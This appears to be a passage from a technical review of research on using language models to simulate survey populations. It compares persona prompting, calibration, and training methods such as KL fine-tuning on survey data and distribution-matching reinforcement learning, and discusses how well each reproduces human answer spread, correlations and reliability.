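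A method can also improve the totals without improving the correlations. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, used 193 World Values Survey questions to compare persona prompts with a model fine-tuned on Reddit posts by particular groups. Fine-tuning came closer to the human totals and persona prompts came slightly closer to the correlations, but neither reproduced the human pattern of correlations. They calculated these correlations from the average answers of ten groups, such as Germans and conservatives, so the result is weak evidence of which answers go together in the same person.

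### Simulated people follow the party line

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) examine individuals. They start from the political scientist Philip Converse's argument that most people form opinions issue by issue and only the politically engaged hold consistent sets of views.

They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three US surveys, and had the models answer as each person. One survey asked 622 people 14 questions about five issues, and most answered again ten days later. The others were the 2024 General Social Survey and a survey about federal spending. Two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, answered all three. GPT-6.1-Sol, a closed OpenAI model, answered only the 14-question survey. The table divides each statistic from the simulated answers by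 the same statistic from the human answers, so 1 is a perfect match.

| | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-6.1-Sol | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 | 0.98–1.08 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 | 0.98–1.09 |
| Standard deviation within a party | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 | 1.00–1.04 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 | 1.01–1.20 |

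Simulated members of each party agree with each other too much, and the parties are too far apart. GPT-6.1-Sol has the most extreme results, but it answered all of a persona's questions in one call, which may have made its answers more consistent.

Correcting the totals did not make the simulated population realistic. When Bang and colleagues matched every question's totals in the ten-day survey, Qwen's answers on unrelated issues were still 1.5 times as correlated as people's, and Gemma's were 2.4 times as correlated.

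### Why noise can look like an improvement

Researchers often try to make personas less stereotyped by raising the temperature, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, or adding a life story. These changes can weaken the correlations simply by making each simulated person answer more randomly. Test-retest reliability reveals this. If $m_i$ is simulated person $i$'s average answer to a question and $v_i$ is the variance of that person's repeated answers, reliability is

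$$R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(m_i)}{\operatorname{Var}(m_i) + \operatorname{mean}(v_i)}$$

The total is 50–50 whether half of the people always say yes and half always say no, or everyone flips a fair coin each time, but reliability is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Random answering also weakens the correlation between questions. If the randomness on one question is independent of the randomness on the other,

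$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{stable}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $r_{\text{stable}}$ is the correlation between people's average answers. Suppose two issues correlate at 0.6 among personas and 0.3 among humans. Adding noise until both reliabilities halve would bring the simulated correlation down to exactly 0.3. The correlation would then be right, although the personas' underlying opinions would still be just as closely tied together as before.

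This largely happened with Qwen on the ten-day survey. After Bang and colleagues corrected the totals within each party and chose the best settings for each remedy, reliability was only 33 to 59 percent of the human level. The plain demographic persona was already at 52 percent, so the remedies did not cause the whole deficit. Among people, 8.1 percent of answers moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint after ten days. The simulated rate was 14.9 to 18.1 percent, so a researcher using the simulation to study opinion change would see about twice as much change as really occurred.

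With Gemma, all but one of the remedies kept reliability at 85 percent of the human level or higher, but they left unrelated issues 1.7 to 2.0 times as correlated as they are among people. Telling Gemma that people hold mixed views was therefore not enough to make its personas realistic.

### Stable traits, sharper answers and published totals

Bang and colleagues' remedy gives each simulated person lasting differences from others in the same party:

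1. Software randomly draws three kinds of hidden trait for each person. These are political engagement, the importance of six values such as tradition and security, and departures from the party's usual view on each issue. The traits stay fixed for the whole survey.
2. The software makes departures more common among less engaged people. The 25 percent with high engagement have none. The 35 percent with medium engagement depart from their party on about half of issues, and the 40 percent with low engagement on about four in five.
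3. The prompt states these traits in words. One strong Democrat, for example, rarely follows politics, is "noticeably more liberal" than similar people on banking and is "noticeably more conservative" on taxes.
4. The software reads the model's probabilities for each answer and sharpens them by raising them to the power $1/0.15$, or about 6.7. This turns a 60–40 split into 94–6. Two independent answers from the same person then agree 88 percent of the time instead of 52.
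5. A monotone transport map adjusts the whole simulated population to match the published toplines or, in the main tests, the totals for each party.

The sharpening step is the opposite of raising the temperature. It removes spread within a person, while the hidden traits add spread between people.

To see how the map works, suppose the simulated totals are 20 percent oppose, 20 percent neutral and 60 percent support, while the published totals are 30, 40 and 30. The software starts at the bottom of the scale. It leaves all the "oppose" answers alone, moves half of the "neutral" answers to "oppose", and moves half of the "support" answers to "neutral". As a matrix, with one row for each original answer, this is

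$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying each persona's answer probabilities by $M$ gives the adjusted probabilities. The map $M$ is monotone, which means that a persona whose answers are consistently more supportive than another's will stay at least as supportive after the adjustment. Much of the correlation between questions therefore remains. With party tables, the software fits a separate map for Democrats, independents and Republicans.

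The map can also add noise. In the example, a persona that was certain to answer "support" now chooses at random between "neutral" and "support". Bang and colleagues found that this noise kept many of the other persona types below human-level reliability, however much the researchers sharpened the answers.

Huang and colleagues train one model to predict the totals and another to generate complete questionnaires. They then match the totals by changing how often each questionnaire appears, without changing any answers. If the generated questionnaires matched Population 1 and the target was 70 percent support for each policy, the four shares would change from 40, 10, 10 and 40 percent to about 61, 9, 9 and 21. This preserves the odds ratio between the two answers, but the model that generates questionnaires needs complete questionnaires from real people as training data. Bang and colleagues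 use individual answers from one survey to choose their settings, but apply the method to the other two surveys with only totals, party tables and a short name for each issue.

### Comparing methods at equal reliability

The correlation error measures the difference between the simulated and human correlation matrices. Noise can lower it, so a fair comparison has to hold reliability constant. Bang and colleagues varied the temperature and sharpening for each method, then estimated the method's error at 90 percent of human reliability. The table includes the error between two human samples, which even a perfect simulation would have.

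| Survey and model | Hidden traits | Best other persona | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day survey, Qwen | 1.65 | 2.15 | 1.10 |
| Ten-day survey, Gemma | 1.70 | 2.16 | 1.10 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 1.11 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.95 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| Federal spending, Qwen | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Federal spending, Gemma | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The hidden-trait personas did best in all six cases, but the last result is weak. They beat every alternative in only 76 percent of random half-samples there, compared with at least 95 percent in the other five cases. The ranking could change without the reliability requirement. With Qwen on the ten-day survey, life-story personas had an error of 1.46, lower than the 1.68 for hidden traits at their chosen settings, but they were less than half as reliable.

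A longer prompt doesn't explain the improvement. Replacing the traits with details about hobbies and routines gave an error of 2.10 for Qwen. But Qwen itself may have contributed little. When Bang and colleagues applied the same traits directly to its answer probabilities, without mentioning them in the prompt, the error at 90 percent of human reliability was 1.74, only slightly worse than the full method's 1.65. For Gemma, the direct adjustment gave 2.46, against 1.70 for the full method, so Gemma did use the descriptions to produce a more realistic pattern.

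The method has other limits. Departures stated in the prompt did not carry over to issues it left out. Gemma's sharpened personas were too stable, with only 0.4 percent of answers switching sides. The totals came from other respondents to the same survey, which makes calibration easier than it would be with totals from an older poll. When Bang and colleagues calibrated the 2024 General Social Survey with totals from 2022, however, the method still had the lowest error at matched reliability.

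Results on GPT-6.1-Sol were mixed. Its interface didn't provide answer probabilities, so sharpening was impossible, and the researchers had to choose a separate scale for the issue departures. With toplines alone, the hidden traits reduced the correlation error to 2.47, compared with 3.91 for the competing personas. With party tables, the hidden traits did worse than the personas, with an error of 2.22 compared with 1.91. The model applied each departure to every question on that issue, which made answers within an issue about twice as correlated as they are among people.

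### Personas built from another questionnaire

Individual differences can come from real people's answers instead of random traits. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave models one person's answers to a psychological test and asked the models to complete a different test as that person. They compared the results with data from 2,058 people who had taken all the tests.

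On a six-question test of whether people always seek the best option, Llama 3.1 70B's answers had an average entropy of 1.24 bits without a persona. The model chose the midpoint 60 percent of the time and never used two of the five options. Giving it people's answers to a personality test raised the entropy to 2.01 bits, close to the 2.20 bits for human answers.

But it didn't give the right answers to the right people. The correlation between a persona's score on this test and the real person's score averaged −0.02 across eight different starting tests, and was only 0.03 even with answers to 14 other tests in the prompt. A simulated population can therefore have a nearly human spread of answers on each question but contain almost no information about who holds which view. This test was the weakest case, though. With 14 tests in the prompt, the average correlation across 19 traits was 0.42.

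Lee and Wang also checked whether the correlations between tests matched those among people. They tried each model's default temperature and two higher ones on six pairs of tests. The table gives the average absolute error in the correlation.

| Temperature | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.406 | 0.254 | 0.228 |
| 0.2 higher | 0.461 | 0.334 | 0.275 |
| 0.4 higher | 0.473 | 0.363 | 0.314 |

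In Lee and Wang's tests, the error rose at every step. In Bang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, a higher temperature reduced Qwen's correlation error, because the correlations between political issues started out too strong. Noise does harm when the correlations are already about right or too weak. Lee and Wang used only 40 simulated people per pair, so each correlation has a typical sampling error of about 0.16, which makes the consistent rise more convincing than the size of any one increase.

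Across 139 pairs at the default temperatures, the simulated correlations correlated with the human ones at 0.70 to 0.73 and had the right sign for 83 to 87 percent of pairs. Their sizes were much less accurate, with an average error of 0.19 to 0.30 in the largest group, 75 pairs of fairly unrelated tests. The human correlations in this group had a standard deviation of 0.15, so assigning every pair the group's average human correlation would have produced a smaller error. Some of the models' error comes from the small samples, but the comparison shows why these evaluations need a baseline without a language model.

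Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė include such a baseline in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026). They asked 37 language models to complete a 68-question workplace survey as 100 of the 263 Lithuanian employees who had taken it. The baseline was a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces each question's answer shares and the correlations between questions. They fitted it to the other 163 employees' answers. On a combined score where 1 is best, it reached 0.82, compared with 0.81 for the best language model and 0.89 for the 100 employees' real answers. A copula needs individual answers to the same questionnaire, so it can't simulate answers to new questions. Where those answers exist, though, it is a demanding comparison that is easy to run.

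### Should a simulated person repeat an answer?

Jang and colleagues found that personas often repeat one answer on every call, while Bang and colleagues complain that personas don't repeat their answers enough. The two groups tested different models and collected the answers differently, which explains part of the apparent conflict.

| Study | Model | Read-out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Repeated sampling, one question per call | Often the same answer every time |
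| Bang and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | Token probabilities | 33–59% of human reliability with the usual remedies |
| Bang and colleagues | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Token probabilities | 85–98% for all but one remedy |
| Bang and colleagues | GPT-6.1-Sol | All questions in one sampled response | At least the human level |
| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | 31 models | All 68 questions in one sampled response, repeated 20 times | Median reliability of 0.87, against 0.78 for people |

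Bang and colleagues say the reliability deficit concerns the open models' token probabilities. In their results, however, Gemma used the same read-out and had almost no deficit with most personas. Low reliability therefore looks mainly like a problem with Qwen's broad answer distributions rather than a general property of simulated people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also found large differences between models, with reliability ranging from 0.52 to 0.93.

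The studies also judge personas against different targets. Jang and colleagues compare totals on single questions, which can be the same whether one person gives several answers or several people each give one. Varying the prompt improved those totals by making each persona's answers more random. Across 20 questions, the increase in a persona's entropy and the improvement in the total had a correlation of 0.73. The added randomness helps estimate a total, but it doesn't create people who reliably disagree with one another.

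Human data suggest how much of each kind of spread a simulation needs. In the ten-day survey, people's test-retest reliability was between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on how strongly they identified with a party. In the earlier example, 30, 40, 45 and 65 percent of four equal-sized groups say yes. If reliability is 0.7, about 7 percent of the variance lies between the groups, 63 percent comes from stable differences between people with the same description, and 30 percent comes from changes between one occasion and the next. Some of those changes are real changes of mind, so random answering accounts for less than 30 percent.

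A simulation with one fixed answer per group loses both the 63 percent and the 30 percent. Adding noise can restore the total variance, but all of the added variance comes from personas changing their answers from one occasion to the next. A realistic persona should therefore give the same answer most of the time when asked again, and two personas with the same demographics should often disagree.

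This also affects how to combine several models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged all the models' answers for each simulated employee, and the result scored 0.56, lower than any individual model. Averaging removed much of the variation between employees. Assigning each simulated employee to one model would avoid this loss, though the models' shared errors would remain.

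## How can training preserve or restore the spread?

The methods so far change how people draw answers from a trained model without changing the model itself. Developers can instead change the training objective so that a model keeps its spread or regains it later. The result depends on which distribution is optimal under that objective. It could be the raters' preferences, the answers in a survey or percentages written in the prompt, and these can differ greatly.

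### Separating spread from the pull to the reference model

In Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues give the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;+\; \alpha H(\pi) \;+\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the reward for spread (with entropy in natural logarithms) and $\beta$ sets the pull to the reference model. If the two are equal, this is the standard objective. The optimum is

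$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right) = \left[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)\right]^{\beta/\alpha}$$

The bracket is the DPO optimum, up to a constant, so raising it to the power $\beta/\alpha$ is the same as sampling whole responses from the DPO model at temperature $\alpha/\beta$.

In theory, a researcher who only needs answer letters could get the same result as Soft Preference Learning by raising the ordinary temperature of the DPO model. In the running example, Soft Preference Learning with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ gives A a probability of 58 percent, the same as a temperature of 10 did, although only 40 percent of the population holds A. Training could still help users of an interface that fixes the temperature at 1, because the trained weights already produce the flatter distribution.

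Slocum and colleagues describe $\alpha = 1$ as proportional representation. The proportions are those of the raters' preferences, and the model matches them exactly only if the reference model favours no answer or $\beta$ is close to zero.

The method needs no new kind of data. It replaces DPO and trains on the same pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, with the loss

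$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\alpha \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The inconvenience is that each value of $\alpha/\beta$ takes a separate training run, while a user can change an ordinary temperature between one call and the next.

Soft Preference Learning should have an advantage on longer outputs, because token-by-token temperature damages fluency. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF with each objective and drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of diversity (distance in meaning, logical disagreement and difference in content) against three measures of quality (win rate on a chat benchmark, average reward and likelihood under the reference model). Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with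 ordinary temperature in all nine combinations. When DPO was also sampled with top-k, top-p or min-p, Soft Preference Learning was still better in six. A good truncation rule therefore recovers part of the benefit without any training.

Their closest test to an opinion survey used 60 political statements, with 32 responses to each. A language model rated how far each response agreed with the statement. The ratings varied about as much for Soft Preference Learning at a whole-response temperature of 2 as for DPO at an ordinary temperature of 1.4, and more than for plain DPO. The DPO responses at 1.4 often broke down into fragments, while the others stayed readable. The test has no human answers for comparison, so it measures only spread.

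Slocum and colleagues got their best results well below $\alpha = 1$. On the hardest grade-school math problems, with 128 attempts at each, plain DPO solved 49 percent. Soft Preference Learning solved 58 percent at a whole-response temperature of 1.1, but only 43 percent at 1.2. They suspect that noise in the preference data explains why lower values of $\alpha$ work better, because a fully proportional model also reproduces the raters' mistakes. The objective treats mistaken and sincere minority preferences the same way, so a developer who wants one model to both solve problems and simulate surveys has to compromise.

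### Protecting variety during supervised fine-tuning

A new preference objective also can't bring back variety that the model lost earlier, and Karouzos and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning did most of the narrowing in one line of Olmo 3 models. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) change both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They start each pretraining document with a short note listing details such as its topic and the people in it. Each fine-tuning response also has a note, but the loss ignores the note's tokens, so the model isn't trained to imitate the narrow range of topics in the fine-tuning data. At inference, the model writes a note and then a response that fits it.

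In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85 percent of the gap in story variety between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. It is only practical for developers who control pretraining. It also preserves the mix of topics in pretraining text, which doesn't measure how many people hold an opinion, so we can learn little from its results about population spread.

### Why survey answers give the right optimum

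Fitting the model to survey answers directly removes the raters from the objective. If $p_i$ is the share of the population that gave answer $i$ and $q_i$ is the model's probability for it, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 q_i$$

When the loss is at its minimum, moving a small amount of probability from one answer to another cannot reduce it, so $p_i/q_i$ must be the same for every answer. Because the population's shares $p_i$ and the model's shares $q_i$ each sum to 1, that ratio must be 1, so $q_i = p_i$. A scoring rule with this property, that reporting the true distribution gives the best expected score, is called proper. The KL divergence from the population to the model has the same optimum because it equals the cross-entropy minus the population's entropy, and training cannot change that entropy.

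In the opening example, the population's own shares of 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent have a cross-entropy of 1.68 bits. The uniform answer scores 2.00, the reversed shares 2.81 and the collapsed model 3.71. The collapsed model does worst because it gives only a third of a percent to each of the three answers that together were chosen by 45 percent of people.

By contrast, rewarding a model for matching individual respondents leads to collapse, because the best strategy is to always give the most common answer. If the model scores a point whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen person, its expected score is $\sum_i p_i q_i$. Always answering A scores 0.55, while answering in the true proportions scores only 0.375.

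Developers can train on one respondent at a time instead of a table of shares, because averaging $-\log_2 q$ over individual people's answers gives the same cross-entropy loss. They have to stop training before the model memorizes each respondent.

Base models are also trained with cross-entropy, but on text, so their loss is lowest when their predictions match how often each continuation appears in text. This scoring rule only rewards matching the distribution that supplied the training answers. It doesn't guarantee a match on questions outside the training data, which are the questions simulations are meant to answer.

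### Fine-tuning on survey results

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to minimize the KL divergence between the distribution of a country's survey answers and the model's probabilities for the answer letters. Their training data came from the World Values Survey and covered 150 questions and 46 countries, for a total of 6,841 distributions. They held out eight African countries, 11 middle-income countries and a set of questions on other topics. The table shows their similarity score, 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon measure, for the two versions of Llama 3 8B.

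| Test | Tuned, before | Tuned, after | Base, before | Base, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.768 | 0.858 |
| New questions, familiar countries | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.749 | 0.770 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.759 | 0.773 |

Survey training can clearly undo the collapse, since the tuned model starts far behind the base model and ends slightly ahead. On new questions, though, most of its gain only brings it level with a base model that had no survey training, and the base model itself barely improves. (By Wasserstein distance the base model gains more, from 0.097 to 0.081 on new questions in familiar countries.)

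Cao and colleagues also replaced the country in the test prompts with a random one. On new questions in familiar countries, the trained chat model scored 0.756 with the random country and 0.777 with the original. Roughly nine-tenths of the improvement therefore did not depend on the country named. The trained models' predictions also differed less between countries than real answers do.

KL did best of the several losses compared, scoring 0.777 on new questions in familiar countries, against 0.746 for cross-entropy. The two losses should give identical updates when both use the survey shares as the target, so the cross-entropy version probably used a different target, such as the most popular answer.

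A much larger set of questions gave better results. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, collected 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the answers of 22 groups defined by traits such as education, income and ideology. They trained four base models on the resulting 70,000 or so distributions with the same KL loss. They then tested the models on OpinionQA, whose polls they had left out of training, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance.

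| Model | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, trained | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Uniform answer | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
| Second human sample | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

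These results are the strongest evidence for survey training because they include two reference points, the uniform answer and a limit set by human sampling error. Prompting Llama 2 7B was hardly better than the uniform answer. After training, Llama 3 70B closed 57 percent of the gap between the uniform answer and the human limit on OpinionQA, and 64 percent on the General Social Survey. Modular Pluralism, which uses comments from community models, scored 0.285 on OpinionQA, much worse than the uniform answer.

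The trained model also used the group named in the prompt. Suh and colleagues compared six levels of education, only two of which appeared in training. As with real answers, the trained model's predictions for one level fitted people at nearby levels better than people at distant ones, a pattern the base model didn't show. Training included no age groups, but it still closed 45 percent of the gap between prompting and the human limit for them, compared with 47 percent for the groups it included.

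More data should help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training set produced 72 to 78 percent of the total improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07, still more than twice the human limit. This estimate extrapolates far beyond anything they tested. The models' pretraining text may also have included public results from the test surveys, and survey training could make those results easier to recall.

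Suh and colleagues' training replaces instruction and preference tuning, while Cao and colleagues' can start from either a base model or a chat model. Cao and colleagues warn that the resulting models are useful only for predicting survey answers. This limitation matters less because both teams used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the originals unchanged. A research group can therefore keep its chatbot and load the survey weights when it needs them. However, when Wu and colleagues applied Cao and colleagues' method to four models, one got worse.

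### Training on many kinds of varied answers

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, apply cross-entropy to a much wider range of material. Their collection has more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinions, ratings, poems and draws from random distributions. Training works as follows:

1. Each training sequence starts with a description of a task, such as answering survey questions as one particular person.
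2. Several examples follow in random order. Each has an output and, where needed, an input such as the survey question.
3. The loss counts only the outputs. The first output depends on the description alone, so the model has to cover everything that might plausibly come next. For later outputs it can also use the earlier examples.
4. In a fifth of the sequences, the software leaves out the description, so the model has to work out the task from the examples.
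5. The model goes through the data once, which limits memorization.

The Spectrum Tuning paper trained base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on seven datasets from sources outside the training set. Spectrum Tuning brought the answer distributions closer to the target than the base models did in 10 of 21 model-dataset pairs, made no significant difference in 10 and did worse in one. On GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma's Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target was 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning, 0.094 for the base model and 0.270 for the developer's instruction-tuned version. For Qwen, it gave no improvement over the base model.

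Most of the advantage over chat models therefore comes from avoiding the usual tuning. But these scores rescale the probabilities of the valid answers to sum to 1, which makes the base models look better than they are. When given a description and no examples, the base models put only about half their probability on valid answers, whereas the Spectrum-Tuned models put over 90 percent.

Sorensen and colleagues also varied the starting model and the data. The next table averages the divergence over all the models and datasets.

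| Training | Training sequences | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | | 0.083 |
| Developer's instruction tuning | | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the base model | 38,800 | 0.069 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the instruction-tuned model | 38,800 | 0.069 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the base model, less data | 3,900 | 0.086 |
| Same format, but tasks that test knowledge and skills | 3,900 | 0.111 |

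Training from the instruction-tuned model gave the same result as training from the base model. This is good evidence that further training can restore lost spread, even though Sorensen and colleagues designed the method to replace ordinary tuning. But training on only a tenth of the sequences left the model no closer to the targets than a base model without this training.

Accuracy in predicting individuals' answers changed much less. Given some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma predicted the next answer correctly 42.6 percent of the time after Spectrum Tuning, 42.1 percent as a base model and 40.4 percent after ordinary instruction tuning. The calibration errors were 0.006, 0.015 and 0.223, respectively. Ordinary tuning reduced accuracy only slightly and mostly made the model overconfident, which is the kind of error that adjusting the temperature can correct.

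Models trained with Spectrum Tuning are less useful in general than instruction-tuned ones. On standard tests of ability, they performed about as well as the base models and generally worse than the instruction-tuned models. They also often ignored precise requests, such as to answer in five words.

### Training a model to sample from a given distribution

Arabi and colleagues try to train an instruction-tuned model to draw answers in the proportions the prompt states without losing its other abilities. They use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that draws a group of answers to one prompt, scores each one and makes those with above-average scores more likely.

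Only a whole group can match a distribution, so the obvious score is the group's distance from the target. But every answer in the group then gets the same score, none is above average, and the model learns nothing. Arabi and colleagues instead score each answer by whether the rest of the group gives it too often or too rarely:

$$A_i = 2\left(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the answer, $q(x_i)$ is its target share and $\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)$ is its share among the other answers in the group. Suppose the target is 70–30 and a group of 64 contains 60 As and 4 Bs. Each A scores −0.47 and each B scores 0.50. After GRPO subtracts the group's average, these become −0.06 and 0.92, so training strongly favours B. Without that subtraction, the updates on average reduce the squared distance $\sum_x (\pi(x)-q(x))^2$, which is zero only when the model matches the target. Subtracting the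 average adds a slight pull towards fewer answers, but with groups of 64 this shifts the optimum by at most 0.016 in total variation, provided the model can assign any probabilities.

The size of the score matters for rare answers. When Arabi and colleagues scored answers only as too common or too rare, regardless of how far off they were, rare answers did not settle at their targets. They calculated that an answer with a target of 0.1 percent would keep gaining until the model gave it about 1.1 percent of the time.

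The formula also implies a limit for badly collapsed models. If all 64 answers are A, every score equals the average of −0.6, so nothing changes. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance would almost never appear in a group, so it could rarely be reinforced. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, because it raises the probability of B whether or not the model ever produces it.

Arabi and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained it on 80 targets from common probability distributions, then tested it on 100 targets from five other families. The sampling error in the table is total variation minus the total variation a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

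| Method | Sampling error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy training matched the training targets more closely than reinforcement learning did, and had lower error on new settings of the same families (0.094 against 0.161). But it badly damaged the model's other abilities, while reinforcement learning did not. This difference matters if the same model has to both hold a conversation and sample answers in the right proportions. An error of 0.376 on new families is still large.

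Arabi and colleagues then trained the model on opinion questions from GlobalOpinionQA and on draws from urns of coloured balls, with the target percentages in each prompt. On new prompts from these tasks, the sampling error fell by 80 to 92 percent. With ordinary temperature, the error was 0.25 on both tasks, compared with 0.04 and 0.03 after training. On book preferences, which were not in the training data, the error fell by 61 to 72 percent. The model's MMLU score dropped by 2.1 points. The training takes only one to three hours on a single graphics processor, but they tried it only on this small model.

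The test that leaves the percentages out of the prompt is more relevant to surveys, because ordinary software can already sample from stated percentages. In that test, the model had to infer the shares from context, such as the respondent's country or the balls in the urn. Training reduced the error by 56 to 69 percent. The model may have learned something about how people in different countries answer, but some of the gain could come simply from spreading its answers more evenly across the options.

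## What can training recover that inference-time fixes cannot?

Training takes more work than adjusting a model's outputs, so it makes most sense where adjustment fails. Jo compared the two approaches on OpinionQA, using the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Jo trained the model on 70 percent of the questions, minimizing cross-entropy against the survey shares, and used 15 percent to choose settings and 15 percent for testing.

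| Method | Human answers it needs | Mean Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | Training questions | 0.17 |
| A separate temperature for each question | Every question, including the one it corrects | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning, scored on test questions | Training questions | 0.13 |

The fair comparison is between fine-tuning and the single temperature, because neither uses human answers to the test questions. The single temperature achieved a little over half of fine-tuning's improvement. However, this result comes from one small model in a workshop paper. Jo doesn't report a score for the uniform answer, but it scored 0.178 in Suh and colleagues' tests on OpinionQA. If Jo scaled the distances in the same way, the single temperature did little more than flatten the model's answers.

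### Answers in the wrong order

Training can raise any answer above any other, which temperature scaling cannot do because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Fine-tuning beat the single temperature but not the separate temperatures, so Jo's claim that it beat temperature scaling is only partly true. The separate temperatures scored 0.11, compared with 0.13 for fine-tuning, without reordering any answers. Fine-tuning could therefore have reached its score mainly by learning how confident to be on each question, without improving the order much.

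Jo could separate the two effects by also fitting a temperature for each question to the fine-tuned model, using the true answers. Any remaining error would come only from putting the answers in the wrong order or getting the relative gaps between them wrong. If that error were well below 0.11, training would have improved something that temperature cannot.

Other results suggest that training may change how a model ranks answers less than hoped. Spectrum Tuning, which trains on many kinds of varied answers, barely improved accuracy at predicting individuals' answers. That accuracy depends on which answer the model ranks first.

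Some inference-time methods can also change the order of the answers. Mixing in a base model's logits can correct the order if the base model has it right, and a distribution that the model writes out may rank the answers differently from its token probabilities. Jo tested neither method, so the study doesn't show that correcting a wrong order requires training.

Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. The eight topics included politics, religion, technology and trust in institutions. Training on one topic brought the answers closer to the survey on nearly every other topic. The gains were largest between related topics, such as from politics to trust. That pattern suggests the model learned something about opinions, but making it less overconfident in general would also help on every topic. A temperature fitted to each training topic would have shown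 how much of the gain came from reducing overconfidence.

### Answers the model almost never gives

Software can read the probability of an unlikely answer to a multiple-choice question and raise it, but it may be unable to identify such an answer when the question is open-ended. Jo's second task used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people to name something. For "Besides books, name something people read", 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards.

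Jo calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer that people had given. Before fine-tuning, these probabilities added up to almost zero, and Jo notes that temperature scaling would not have helped. After fine-tuning, the sum was clearly higher but still far below 1.

In a second test, Jo drew 100 short answers to each question, grouped those with similar meanings and compared the groups with people's answers. The untrained model produced no matching answer for about 30 percent of questions. Fine-tuning reduced this to 20 percent on test questions and 10 percent on training questions. The average total variation distance on test questions fell from 0.74 to 0.67, which is still a poor match.

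Some of this failure may come from the format. Jo cut each answer off after eight tokens, so a chatbot that began with a polite introduction could run out of space before naming anything. Jo also limited each token to the model's six most likely choices, which can remove rare answers. Fine-tuning probably taught the model to answer briefly as well as teaching it what people say. Asking for a list of answers with percentages might have recovered some of the missing answers without training, but Jo didn't try this.

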